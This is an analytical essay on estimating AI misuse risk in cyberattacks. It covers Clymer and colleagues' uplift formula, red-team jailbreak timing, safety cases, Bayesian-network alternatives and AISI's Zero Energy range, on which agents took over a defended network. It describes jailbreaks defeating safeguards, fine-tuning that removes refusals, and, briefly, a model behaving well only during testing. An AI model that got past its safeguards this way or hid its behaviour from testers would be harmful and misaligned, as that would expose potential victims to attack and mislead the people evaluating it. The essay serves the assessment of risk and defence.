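Clymer and colleagues, in their 2024 paper, therefore make secure weights a condition of any safety argument that depends on safeguards. How secure the weights need to be depends on what a thief would gain, which a developer can't judge without testing capability. Protecting every model from foreign intelligence services would be extremely expensive, and pointless for a model that provides no more than a textbook does. Barnett and Thiergart cite expert opinion that a determined state could already steal the weights of leading models in 2024. A developer that can't prevent such a theft needs to know whether a state would gain enough from its model to attempt one.

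A model's safeguards can also be lost without theft. Bowen and colleagues warn that customers who can fine-tune a hosted model may be able to train away its refusals, because attackers have got round the checks on training data. Employees with access to the helpful-only version are another risk.

Even if nothing leaks, the developer needs capability results to decide how strong its safeguards should be. Safeguards that take seven hours of expert work to jailbreak are ample for a model that can't write a working exploit, but they offer very little protection if the model can take over a hospital's network. Giving every model the strongest safeguards available would avoid the question, but it would also block many more harmless requests.

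Barnett and Thiergart's doubts also apply to relying on safeguards. The evidence that attackers can't get past safeguards is that a red team tried and failed, and Bowen and colleagues accept that such tests give only a lower bound on the harm an adversary could cause. A developer that replaces capability results with safeguard results is still drawing a conclusion from failed attempts, and no longer has a measure of what happens if that conclusion is wrong.

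## Can the two results be combined into one estimate of risk?

Some pairs of results can be judged without calculation. If breaking the safeguards takes longer than the model's help would save, few attackers have a reason to try, and if it takes ten minutes, the safeguards barely matter. Cases between these extremes are harder. A developer may know that its model can write exploits and that an expert needs several hours to get past the safeguards, and still have no idea whether a release would add one serious crime a year or a hundred.

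In their example safety case from May 2025, Clymer and colleagues offer an "uplift model", a formula that converts the red team's hours and the capability results into expected damage per year. The developer can then compare that figure with a limit it set beforehand.

### From hours to damage

The calculation needs seven inputs.

| Input | Meaning | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | Number of misuse attempts a year | Expert judgement |
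| *D* | Expected damage from one successful attempt | Expert judgement |
| *T*, with density *f*(*t*) | How much time actors invest in an attempt | Expert judgement |
| *p*ₙₒₙₑ(*t*) | Chance of success after time *t* without the AI model | Expert judgement |
| *p*ₚᵣₑ(*t*) | Chance of success after time *t* with the pre-mitigation model | Experts, using capability evaluations |
| *Q* | Harmful requests an actor makes per unit of time with the pre-mitigation model | Experts, using capability evaluations |
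| *E*(*r*) | Total time needed to get *r* requests past the safeguards | Safeguard evaluation |

Only *E*(*r*) comes more or less directly from a test. Capability evaluations inform *p*ₚᵣₑ and *Q*, but experts still have to estimate a gang's chance of success from a model's score on a cyber range.

The risk in any situation is the number of attempts, times the damage per success, times the average chance of success:

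*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

The integral works out that average. It takes the chance of success for each length of attempt and weights it by the share of actors who would keep going that long. Uplift is then the difference between the risk with the protected model on sale and the risk without it:

*U* = *R*(post) − *R*(none)

Uplift here is an amount of damage across all attackers, so it is close to what other writers call marginal risk. It depends just as heavily on the baseline, *p*ₙₒₙₑ.

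The safeguards enter through one more equation:

*p*ₚₒₛₜ(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*ₚᵣₑ(*r*/*Q*)

With the unprotected model, an actor needs time *r*/*Q* to make *r* requests. With safeguards, the same requests take *E*(*r*) longer. Under the equation, the actor has the same chance of success in both cases, but reaches it later with safeguards. Suppose a gang makes 60 requests a month, so 30 requests take half a month, and getting them past the safeguards takes another half a month. After a full month, the gang has the same chance of success as it would have had after half a month without safeguards.

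The paper's formula for *R*(none) contains *p*ₚᵣₑ, the curve for the unprotected model. This is almost certainly a misprint for *p*ₙₒₙₑ, which the paper defines but never uses in a formula. With *p*ₚᵣₑ, uplift would equal the risk of the protected model minus the risk of the unprotected one. Any safeguard that worked at all would then make uplift negative, which would imply that releasing the model prevents crime. The calculations below use *p*ₙₒₙₑ.

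### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Each year, 100 small criminal groups attempt an attack, and each success costs the victims $5 million. Most groups give up after a month, but some persist for three months or a year. The table gives their chances of success without AI, with the unprotected model, and with the model under each of two sets of safeguards.

| Time invested | Share of groups | No AI | Unprotected model | Safeguards double all time needed | Safeguards cause one half-month delay |
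|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 months | 30% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 12 months | 10% | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.295 |
| Average | | 0.008 | 0.072 | 0.038 | 0.0595 |
| Expected damage a year | | $4m | $36m | $19m | $29.75m |
| Uplift | | | $32m | $15m | $25.75m |

The safeguards that double the time cut uplift by 53%, while the half-month delay cuts it by 20%. If the developer's limit were $20 million of added damage a year, it could release the model with the doubling safeguards but not with the half-month delay.

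In the doubling case, unlocking each request takes as long as using it, so a group with three months achieves only what it could have in six weeks with the unprotected model. The single delay represents a universal jailbreak, which the group spends half a month finding before working at full speed. Groups that quit after a month do equally badly in both cases. A group that persists for a year loses six months to the doubling safeguards but only half a month to the single delay. The single delay therefore removes only 2% of that group's uplift. Such persistent groups make up a tenth of the total but account for about half of the successes that remain under either set of safeguards.

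A red team that stops at its first successful jailbreak can't tell these two cases apart, because it has measured only where the curve starts to rise. Patching also matters more than the time to the first jailbreak suggests. If the developer closes each jailbreak soon after attackers start using it, they face the delay repeatedly, and the effect is closer to doubling the time they need than to delaying them once.

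The calculation gives odd results when safeguards are very strong. If nobody could get any request past them, the equation would give every group a zero chance of success and an uplift of minus $4 million. This is because the equation assumes the groups would keep trying to get past the safeguards forever, when in reality they would go back to whatever they did before. A developer should therefore never use a chance of success below *p*ₙₒₙₑ, however strong its safeguards are.

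### If the safeguards fail overnight

An estimate made on launch day goes out of date when somebody finds a better attack. Clymer and colleagues therefore simulate the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak defeats all the safeguards at once. Each attempt in the simulation starts on a random date and advances at the slower, protected rate until the day of the jailbreak. From then on, every attempt advances at the unprotected model's rate. Averaging many runs shows how the risk changes over time.

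In the example, the risk takes three months to cross the developer's limit. It rises gradually because attempts are slow and the people the safeguards had held back still have work to do. The developer has promised to fix the problem or restrict access within a month, which leaves two months to spare.

The simulation preserves the progress attackers have already made. In the worked example, a group three months into its attempt under the doubling safeguards has a 4% chance of success. If the safeguards fail that day, it reaches 10% in six more weeks instead of three more months. The published pseudo-code seems to add the earlier 4% to that 10%, although the 10% already includes it. If Clymer and colleagues ran the simulation that way, they overstated the risk after a failure, and with their settings the true margin would be longer than three months.

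Two other features of the simulation may make the margin look larger than it is. First, the number of attempts stays the same after the jailbreak appears, but a jailbreak that makes the news could attract people who would never have tried otherwise. If attempts doubled, the risk in the worked example would rise towards $72 million a year instead of $36 million. Second, the three months start when the jailbreak appears, while the developer's month starts when it finds out. A developer that took ten weeks to notice would miss the deadline even if it kept its promise. The possibility of such a delay is a practical reason to keep red-teaming after launch and to pay outsiders to report jailbreaks.

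The three-month figure comes from a website's example settings, which readers can change. A developer would have to run the simulation with its own estimates before relying on any margin.

### From the estimate to a safety case

The developer's safety case has to show that the model with its safeguards adds no more than an acceptable amount of risk. Clymer and colleagues start by converting a verbal risk level in the developer's own policy, such as "high", into a number. The aim is to show that a dangerous model with safeguards is no riskier than a weaker model without them.

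The case then depends on three claims. The first is that the model can raise the risk above the limit only by helping novices along one route to harm. The second is that the safeguards and the developer's response policy keep the risk from that route below the limit. The third is that the safeguards will stay in place as long as the model is on sale.

The claim about safeguards and response draws on both the uplift calculation and the simulation. For the claim to hold, the risk must stay below the limit for the next month even if the safeguards collapse today, because the developer may need that month to respond. A model whose estimated risk is just under the limit would fail this test, so allowing for the response time builds in a safety margin. A developer that could respond in a week would need a smaller margin.

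Much of the evidence for these claims is expert judgement. Experts judge whether the test requests represent what an attacker would ask, and whether the assumptions and the values they themselves chose are cautious. The red team's hours are measured, but converting them into an estimate of damage relies mostly on opinion.

One piece of the evidence is also out of date. To rule out the possibility that the model behaves well only during testing, the safety case relies partly on the claim that the model can't cause large-scale harm on its own. That claim was reasonable for chatbots in May 2025, but since the Hugging Face break-in, a developer using the template for a current model would need a different argument to replace it.

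Confidence also falls quickly as a chain of claims gets longer. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) note in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that high confidence in the main claim of a safety case requires extremely high confidence in every claim beneath it. If a case rests on ten independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. To be 95% sure that all ten are true, the developer would need to be about 99.5% sure of each. Multiplying the probabilities can mislead, however, because the same experts may have judged several of the claims, and one mistaken belief could undermine them all.

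### Do the assumptions hold?

The uplift calculation relies on six assumptions. Clymer and colleagues admit that some are false, but argue that a developer can make each one conservative. The paper defines several inputs in terms of attempts to synthesise a dangerous pathogen, which is slow work. The assumptions suit that kind of harm much better than hacking.

They assume that nobody succeeds without spending at least two weeks on an attempt. Suppose that a gang starting from scratch could achieve a working intrusion in 10 hours with the unprotected model, and that the safeguards take 6 hours to break. If the gang expected a ransom and was prepared to spend a month on the job, the extra 6 hours would barely change its chance of success, so the safeguards would remove almost none of the uplift. The same delay might deter a teenager with only a free afternoon.

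The developer's response is also too slow for such an attack. Even with daily patching, the gang would have time to finish two 10-hour intrusions before the jailbreak stopped working, and other gangs could use the same jailbreak on the same day. Against attacks that take hours, the developer needs protections that interrupt the work, such as classifiers that block answers as the model writes them, or that keep the gang out, such as identity checks. Clymer and colleagues accept that a developer probably couldn't update its safeguards quickly enough in such cases, and leave fast attacks as an open question.

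The assumption about the number of requests has a similar problem. The red-team test allows only three successful requests before patching a jailbreak, which is a fair substitute for daily patching if the attacker is growing cells. But an AI agent attacking a network can make hundreds of requests in a day, so it would get far more from a jailbreak than the red team could, and the test would overstate the protection.

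The calculation also assumes the same number of attempts whether or not the model is on sale, but cheaper and easier attacks will probably tempt more people to try. If the release in the worked example doubled the number of attempts to 200 a year, expected damage under the doubling safeguards would be $38 million, more than the $36 million calculated for the unprotected model. The uplift would be $34 million instead of $15 million. A developer can allow for this by assuming more attempts if the model is released, but it would have to guess how many more.

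Clymer and colleagues also list the independence of attempts as an assumption. This matters less for the expected damage than one might think, because the average number of successes doesn't depend on whether they come one at a time or all together. An average of 3.8 successes a year could mean three or four in most years, or none for nine years and 38 in the tenth. The second pattern could do far more damage than one would estimate from the average, since 38 hospitals attacked in the same month would be competing for the same specialists to restore their systems. Attackers who share what they learn also raise one another's chances of success, which raises the average.

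In this calculation, the model and its safeguards change only how much time attackers need. A real model could also increase the risk by leading attackers to choose richer targets or do more damage once inside. The formula also leaves out deterrence, which can reduce the risk without slowing attackers down. Someone who has to show identification, and who knows that the developer reports serious cases to the police, may decide not to start.

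The remaining assumption is that attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards. The hospital gang has no reason to do this. It could use whatever the protected model will answer and put the refused questions to a weaker model with no safeguards. The red team's hours would then overstate how much the safeguards slow the gang down. However, red-team members can choose the easiest requests first, which pushes their hours towards understating the delay.

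When novices attempt something slow, a careful developer can deal with most of these problems by choosing pessimistic numbers. This doesn't work for fast cyberattacks, because no choice of *a* or *D* will make a response that takes a month quick enough.

### Other ways of doing the sum

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine risk models of cyberattacks, each for a different combination of attacker, target and method. In each, risk depends on the number of attackers, how often each attacks, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage if it does. They broke each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics and techniques. They used threat intelligence and past cases to estimate the risk with little or no AI. Then they estimated how each factor would change if attackers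 had an AI model with a given score on Cybench or BountyBench, two sets of hacking tasks.

For one scenario, nine security experts made these estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. To get more estimates, the researchers also had language models act as experts, and one person checked for implausible values. A Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws values from the estimated ranges, then produced a spread of possible annual damage.

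The AI models of 2025 raised the estimated total risk in seven of the nine scenarios. All four factors contributed, and none was the main driver across scenarios. This is evidence against holding the number of attempts and the damage fixed, as Clymer and colleagues do, but it is only modest evidence because it comes from the beliefs of human and simulated experts, not from what criminals have done. The human experts' estimates also varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than for probabilities. They varied more as the benchmark tasks got harder, so the estimates are least reliable for the most capable models. The simulated experts tended to give lower estimates of uplift than the humans, with less uncertainty, which is a reason not to replace people with them.

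Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, recommend Bayesian networks for the same purpose. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has several possible states with a probability for each, and an arrow from one variable to another means the state of the first changes the probabilities of the second. In their phishing example, how well the AI writes and how good the target's email filter is both affect whether an employee opens a malicious email.

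A small version shows how this works. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment in which 54% of people clicked on a link in personalised emails that an automated AI system had produced, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a quarter of the phishing emails sent to a hospital are of the AI kind, and that its filter stops 90% of ordinary ones but only 60% of the AI ones. The chance that any one phishing email leads to a click is then:

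(0.25 × 0.4 × 0.54) + (0.75 × 0.1 × 0.12) = 0.063

The network can also work back from an outcome to its likely cause. If someone at the hospital has clicked, there is an 86% chance that the email was AI-written, because such emails account for 0.054 of the 0.063 probability of a click. The network can be used to compare remedies as well. If the hospital retrained its filter to stop 90% of the AI emails too, the chance of a click would fall from 6.3% to about 2.3%.

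This makes the target's defences easier to include than in the uplift model, although Clymer and colleagues leave room for them. Better defences would lower *D* or the chances of success without changing the evasion time *E*(*r*). In the worked example, backups that halved the damage from each attack would also halve the uplift from the unprotected model, almost as large a cut as the doubling safeguards make. The AI Security Institute accordingly describes hardening critical infrastructure as another route to an acceptable release.

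Networks are also easier to update. Entering new red-team results or crime figures changes the probabilities of all the connected variables. Jackson and colleagues prefer this approach to Monte Carlo simulation, which they say typically needs established historical data. The two methods can be combined, though. Murray, Quarks and colleagues drew their attack steps as a Bayesian network and then ran Monte Carlo simulations on it, using expert estimates where data was missing.

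Building a network doesn't supply the missing numbers. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that data on AI-enabled attacks are scarce and that security companies may exaggerate threats such as phishing in their reports to sell products. Someone also has to keep revising the network's structure as attackers change their methods. The network is hard to check because there is no objective record of risks crossing an intolerable level. The most important problem for combining the two kinds of test is that they found no standard method of turning an evaluation result into a probability. A network can show that a model's hacking score affects the chance of a break-in, but someone has to decide by how much.

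Other methods need less precise inputs. Murray, Barrett and colleagues describe a method by Rodriguez and others that measures how much AI reduces the cost of an attack's bottlenecks, defined as steps that use at least 10% of the attacker's resources. Cost is easier to observe than probability, but reducing an attack's cost doesn't necessarily make it more successful. Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands of likelihood, and multiply the chance that a capability exists by the chance that someone misuses it and the chance that the misuse leads to harm. The bands reflect how little anyone knows, but they are too coarse to distinguish between the two sets of safeguards in the worked example.

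An evaluation can also report the two results separately. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, reports a model's refusal rate alongside the severity of the answers it does give, and includes the product of compliance and severity only as a secondary figure. Suppose one model answers 1% of harmful requests, with an average severity of 0.9 out of 1, and another answers 90% of them with an average severity of 0.01. Both products are 0.009, so anyone who saw only the product would treat the models alike. But a published jailbreak could make the first model extremely dangerous, while it would add little to the harm the second can do, because the second already answers most harmful requests.

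### Is a guessed number better than none?

Ziosi and colleagues raise the main objection to this arithmetic, which is that numbers are easy to compare and add up but can leave out uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. This is especially likely when people use them to compare different kinds of risk or to decide where to spend money. In the same review, they warn that safety cases can create a false sense of safety, because an argument about known routes to harm can't rule out unknown ones.

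In the worked example, suppose the experts can say only that there are between 30 and 300 attempts a year, and that each success costs between $1 million and $10 million. The uplift under the doubling safeguards could then be anywhere from $0.9 million to $90 million. If a developer reported only a figure of $15 million, its readers would not know that the range was hundredfold.

Better experiments would reduce the uncertainty in some of the inputs, but not quickly. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues could only narrow the factor by which a model multiplies novices' chances of success to between 0.74 and 2.62. If that range applied to the worked example's average success rate of 0.008, the result would be between about 0.006 and 0.021, so it would still be unclear whether the unprotected model helped the attackers at all.

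Jackson and colleagues are only partly right that Bayesian networks avoid false precision by using ranges of probability instead of single figures. A range is less misleading than a single figure if the experts make it wide enough, but a narrow range around a bad guess is just as misleading, and experts can be wrong about how uncertain they are. Murray, Quarks and colleagues found that their experts differed a great deal in how confident they were about judging their own uncertainty.

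Clymer and colleagues call their formula a toy model with highly uncertain values, and recommend caution wherever the conclusion is sensitive to the formula's details. They argue that an uncertain calculation is still usually more helpful than none. Choosing pessimistic values everywhere has drawbacks too, since evaluations that keep "crying wolf" would burden developers for no benefit and might teach people to ignore them.

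Murray, Quarks and colleagues go further and advise against using their exact figures for decisions at present. They published the figures so that experts could see where they disagree. Two people who both call a risk "significant" may mean very different things, and neither can be proved wrong. But if a calculation predicts ten times the usual damage and the crime figures barely change, someone can find the mistake.

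Other industries have come to trust risk estimates this way, but AI is far from doing so. Murray, Barrett and colleagues cite the US rule that failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Aviation can check such claims against decades of flights and accidents. Few recorded harms from AI misuse can be traced directly to a model, so the early estimates will mostly go unchecked. Even a perfect estimate wouldn't settle how much damage is acceptable, which Jackson and colleagues think society should decide rather than statisticians.

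The objection is much weaker against comparing sets of safeguards than against using a single total to approve a release. The number of attempts and the damage per success multiply every result in the worked example equally, so the cuts of 53% and 20% stay the same whether there are 30 attempts a year or 300. Those percentages do depend on how long attackers persist. If every group persisted for a year, the doubling safeguards would cut uplift by 40% and the single delay by 2%. If every group gave up after a month, both would cut it by 50%. The single delay does no better than the doubling safeguards in any of these cases, so the developer can be fairly confident about which safeguards to build, even though it can't say how much crime they will prevent.

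When a developer has to compare a total with a limit, it can report how much each input would have to change to reverse the answer. With $5 million of damage per success and a limit of $20 million, the doubling safeguards keep the model within the limit for up to 133 attempts a year. Police and security companies may not know the number of attempts, but they can say whether it is likely to be well below 133 or far above it, and the developer would have to respond to their assessment before release.

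## Do the target's own defences change what a capability score means?

A success rate in a cyber test describes how a model performs against a particular target. The models that took over "The Last Ones" in the spring of 2026 faced a small, weakly defended network, and AISI couldn't say how they would do against a stronger one. It planned new ranges with automated defences and real-time incident response, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. On 1 December 2026, AISI published the first results from Zero Energy, the hardest range it has built so far.

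### Zero Energy

Zero Energy simulates the network of a company doing commercially sensitive research. AISI spent five months building it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* describes three separately administered groups of Windows accounts and computers, one each for the company's offices, network management and research. Staff log in through a single sign-on service, administrators have a dedicated workstation, and the computers sign or encrypt the traffic between them. The computers also run endpoint protection, software that watches each machine for malicious activity.

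In earlier ranges, AISI planted a route for the attacker to find. Zero Energy has no planted route, and the NCSC's reviewers found no complete path to the goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

The model started on a computer with hacking tools and a network connection, but no passwords. It had to recover the hash, or scrambled form, of the chief administrator's password for the research computers. Windows networks often accept the hash in place of the password, so whoever holds it can usually control those machines. AISI gave the model this goal and no hints.

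| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

Even allowing for chance, 12 successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate of at least 74% on this range, and 11 in 11 imply at least 72%, both at 95% confidence. The agents also formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, a way of working AISI hadn't seen on its earlier ranges.

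Many news reports gave a much shorter time. Anews' *OpenAIs GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UKs toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) says the model broke in after five hours and 18 minutes, and The Jakarta Post also gives just over five hours. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* explains that this was the fastest of the 12 runs and cost about $50. The median run took nearly three times as long.

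The median is the better guide to a single attempt, but the fastest run matters too, because an attacker needs only one success. Someone with about $2,000 could start 12 copies at once and use whichever finished first. On a monitored network, though, running 12 copies would also give the defenders more chances to notice the attack.

GPT-5.6 Sol did well on Irregular's single-skill challenges but never got through Zero Energy. A high score on easier tests can therefore be a poor guide to what a model can do against better defences. But both Astra models beat the same defences in every completed run, even though AISI had expected no public model to solve the range in 2026.

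### Which way does each caveat push the result?

Most of the differences between the test and a real attack on a similar company made the task easier, but some made it harder.

| Condition in the test | Likely effect on the estimate |
|---|---|
| AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards | Overstates what an ordinary customer could do |
| Nobody responded to alerts | Overstates success against a monitored network |
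| AISI had turned off a Windows security feature | Probably overstates success |
| The systems lacked patches from September onwards | Overstates success against companies that patch quickly |
| A misconfigured router exposed internal systems | Overstates success from outside the network |
| The goal was a single password hash | Overstates harm, which needs further steps |
| The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or old systems | Could go either way |
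| The agents had no human help, no internet and limited budgets | Understates what a well-equipped attacker could do |

The missing safeguards matter for judging who could carry out the attack, not how well the network was protected. OpenAI says its public version has stricter limits, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN.

Probably the most important caveat is that the range had no responders. Endpoint protection could act automatically, but no person or AI system could investigate an alert and disconnect a machine. How much this inflates the result depends on who is watching the real network. If a hospital's security staff work from nine to five on weekdays, an attacker has 16 hours on a weeknight, slightly more than GPT-6.2 Astra's median run, and 64 hours over a weekend, enough for GPT-6 Astra's median run. For much of the week, that hospital is quite like the range because nobody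 is there to respond. A team on duty around the clock would have a good chance of interrupting a 15-hour attack if it noticed and acted in time.

A model trying to stay hidden might also need longer, or fail. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra was hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading detection. The improvement that got Astra through Zero Energy may therefore help much less against an alert security team.

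The effect of the missing Windows feature is harder to assess. AISI turned off virtualisation-based security because it didn't work well on the range's simulated machines. The feature includes Credential Guard, which isolates some stored login secrets from the rest of the system. The agents were looking for a login secret, so turning the feature off may have helped them, but only a run with it on could show how much.

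The router error let the agents disguise their connections as internal traffic and reach protected services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. For the hospital gang, this would be like skipping the email to the ward manager. Mathur reports that AISI plans to correct the error and test agents starting both outside and inside the network. Separate results for the two starting positions would show which part of an attack is difficult for a model.

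The error is still somewhat realistic, however. AISI's review missed it, and real companies also have mistakes in their networks that nobody has noticed. The error makes Zero Energy weaker than its designers intended, but not necessarily weaker than a typical company.

The network's simplicity also makes it easier to attack in some ways and harder in others. A small network is easier to explore, but one with no staff to deceive and no forgotten server lacks two common ways in. AISI also notes that most organisations use cloud services to manage logins. A model that can defeat an office-based login system may be better or worse at attacking a cloud-based one.

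A smaller token budget would have made the defences look more effective. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, so at least half of its runs would have failed under the 50-million-token limit that AISI has used for its hacking puzzles. AISI thinks a better harness, more computing or a human guide could improve the results further. Every completed run already succeeded, so such gains would appear as lower costs, faster attacks or success against harder targets.

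### A floor for the model, but not for break-ins

AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", while the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, warns against reading them as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He adds that they are no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine. These statements are compatible because AISI is describing the models' abilities and Haigh is describing organisations. The runs show that the models can do at least this much under the test conditions, but they don't establish a minimum success rate against real companies, which could be far below 74% where someone responds to alerts.

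Haigh thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks without human help, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. The simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He says such attacks would be detectable, but detection helps only if defenders react in time.

Some of the confusion comes from the word "hardened". Irregular found in its tests that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". AISI found that the same model could take over a network that AISI also called hardened, although the network had old patches and nobody responding to attacks. The two results would conflict only if the targets were equally well protected.

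OpenAI also uses the word "hardened" in its definition of Critical cyber capability, its highest level. A model can reach that level by carrying out novel attacks from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a general goal. Anews reports that AISI's researchers said their findings supported the conclusion that both Astra models had reached it. The novelty of the attacks is good evidence for this. It is less clear that the models carried out the attacks from start to finish, since the router let them bypass an early stage. A claim about hardened targets would be much easier to check if the evaluator gave the date of the patches, the protections in use, the attacker's starting point and who was responding to the attack.

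### Building a target that fights back

Capture-the-flag exercises rarely include the monitoring that a real attacker would face. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) gives this as one reason for building custom ranges. Testers can add defences in stages, starting with a filter that blocks suspicious traffic, then software that responds to activity it detects, and finally people or AI agents who investigate and change the network during the attack.

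PACEbench, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, takes the first of these steps. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *PACEbench*, object that most hacking tests make a "presumption of guilt", meaning that the model knows its target has a flaw. Their benchmark has four kinds of task, all based on publicly known flaws in real software:

| Task | Number | What makes it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Single flaw | 17 | The flaw itself, which 30% to 86% of human practitioners could exploit |
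| Mixed network | 7 | Most versions hide vulnerable machines among secure ones |
| Chain | 5 | The model must use one machine to reach the next |
| Defended flaw | 3 | A firewall stands in front of the vulnerable website |

Each defended task uses a different web application firewall, a program that inspects requests to a website and blocks those that look like attacks. The researchers installed the latest stable versions, which had no publicly known weaknesses. A model therefore had to find a new way round the firewall to reach the flaw behind it. It got five attempts of up to 150 steps each, and passed if any attempt retrieved the flag.

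All seven models scored zero on the defended tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest reported total, 0.241 out of 1. The researchers concluded that the models of the time didn't yet pose a general threat in cyber offence.

Three tasks are too few to conclude much about defences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved only 7 of the 17 single-flaw tasks, which had no firewall. If the firewalls had made no difference and the flaws behind them were of average difficulty, it would still have had about a 20% chance of failing all three. The failure of all seven models is better evidence that the firewalls worked, unless those three flaws were unusually hard to exploit. Testers can settle this by running the same attack with and without the defence. The difference between the two success rates measures the defence's effect, whereas a score of zero with the defence on may only mean that the model couldn't exploit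 the flaw.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a February update that tested ten newer models, gives contradictory results for defended targets. Its text states that no model got past any firewall, but its table of scores gives GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and MiniMax-M2.1 0.333 each, which is one success in three. The models' total scores include those successes, so this isn't just a misprint in one column. Without them, Claude Sonnet 4.5's total would fall from 0.335 to about 0.27. Until the laboratory corrects the text or the table, the update isn't reliable evidence of whether firewalls stop these models.

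The update also used a different harness, which may have made its scores too low. In the original study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 65% higher with the researchers' own harness than with the one they later used for the update. Even a correct zero from February would be a poor guide to the Astra models. All the models in the update failed its longest chain of attacks, which combined three flaws across two networks, but by December two models were taking over a whole company network.

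No benchmark or cyber range has yet tested a strong model against a skilled human team. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* provides some evidence on automated responders. The company claims that when its automated defender closed ports and changed rules during an attack, attackers' success fell to between 0% and 55%. Alias Robotics promotes its own defensive technology, so its claim needs independent confirmation. Even if the claim holds, a defence that stops every attack on one network and fewer than half on another can't justify a general reduction in a model's capability score.

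### When defenders have the model too

The same ability that lets a model break into a network can help the network's owner find the weakness before an attacker does. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces a joint article with the NCSC, which describes how defenders can use models to search their systems for flaws, sort through alerts, and take immediate action such as isolating a suspicious program.

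There are signs that the first of these works. In Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*, an NCSC official says the British government is finding vulnerabilities that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a UK government case study, describes a wider effort to try frontier models in public-sector cyber defence. But finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until somebody fixes it, so it would be more useful to know how many of these flaws the government has fixed and how quickly.

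Liu, Yu and colleagues propose a way to test whether an AI agent can repair a hacked website. One agent attacks the site and writes a report on how it got in. A second agent, running on the same model, reads the report and the site's source code, writes a patch and restarts the service. The defender succeeds only if the patch blocks the attack and the site still works. The second condition matters because a hospital could make its remote-access software impossible to hack by unplugging it, but that would lock out its own doctors. In one respect the defender's task is easier than a real hospital's, because the defender starts with a description of a successful attack, which a hospital seldom has before the damage is done.

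Developers can also give defenders a head start. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it withheld the model from the public but let software suppliers use it through Project Glasswing to find and fix flaws in their products. OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives security companies access for work with their customers. SpecterOps (2026) announced that it had joined, and it was later named as AISI's partner on Zero Energy. A company that helps test a developer's models while relying on that developer for access has a potential conflict of interest. The NCSC's involvement in the review provides some protection, and nothing suggests that SpecterOps's reliance on OpenAI affected the result.

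A head start reduces risk only if suppliers find the flaws, write the fixes and get customers to install them before attackers have an equivalent model. AI most clearly speeds up finding the flaws. The supplier of a web browser that updates itself can do all three in days, but a hospital scanner running software that its maker no longer supports may never be patched. RUSI, a London defence think tank, argued after Mythos that such abilities would probably spread beyond any one model. Haigh cites an AISI estimate that open-weight models trail the leading ones by four to six months, and expects them to have abilities like Astra's during 2027. Early access therefore gives defenders limited time, and how they use it matters more than how many of them have access.

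The same model can affect two targets differently if one installs patches faster than the other. Suppose a supplier publishes a fix for the hospital's remote-access software. Attackers can compare the old and new versions to locate the flaw. If they need ten days to write an exploit and the hospital installs the fix after 14, it is exposed for four days. If a model cuts the attackers' work to one day, the hospital is exposed for 13 days. A hospital that installs the fix within 12 hours is safe from this exploit in both cases.

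This is why Haigh wants organisations to patch exposed systems within hours instead of days. Fast patching doesn't protect against a flaw the supplier doesn't know about, so he also recommends continuous monitoring, tested backups and disconnecting systems that don't need to be on the internet. NCSC New Zealand goes further and advises organisations to assume attackers will get in.

### Should a developer get credit for other people's defences?

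A developer could argue that its model is acceptable to release because hospitals, banks and software suppliers have had time to prepare. This argument deserves serious consideration because risk depends on the harm an attack causes, which good backups can greatly reduce. Targets' defences also keep working when the model's safeguards fail or the attacker uses a different model. Once a flaw is repaired, an attacker who depended on it has to find another.

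Defenders also have some natural advantages. They can run a model on their own source code, with full access and no fear of discovery. Haigh says the tools and standards needed to protect the UK from AI-powered attacks already exist. If risk assessments ignored these protections completely, developers would have less reason to pay for them.

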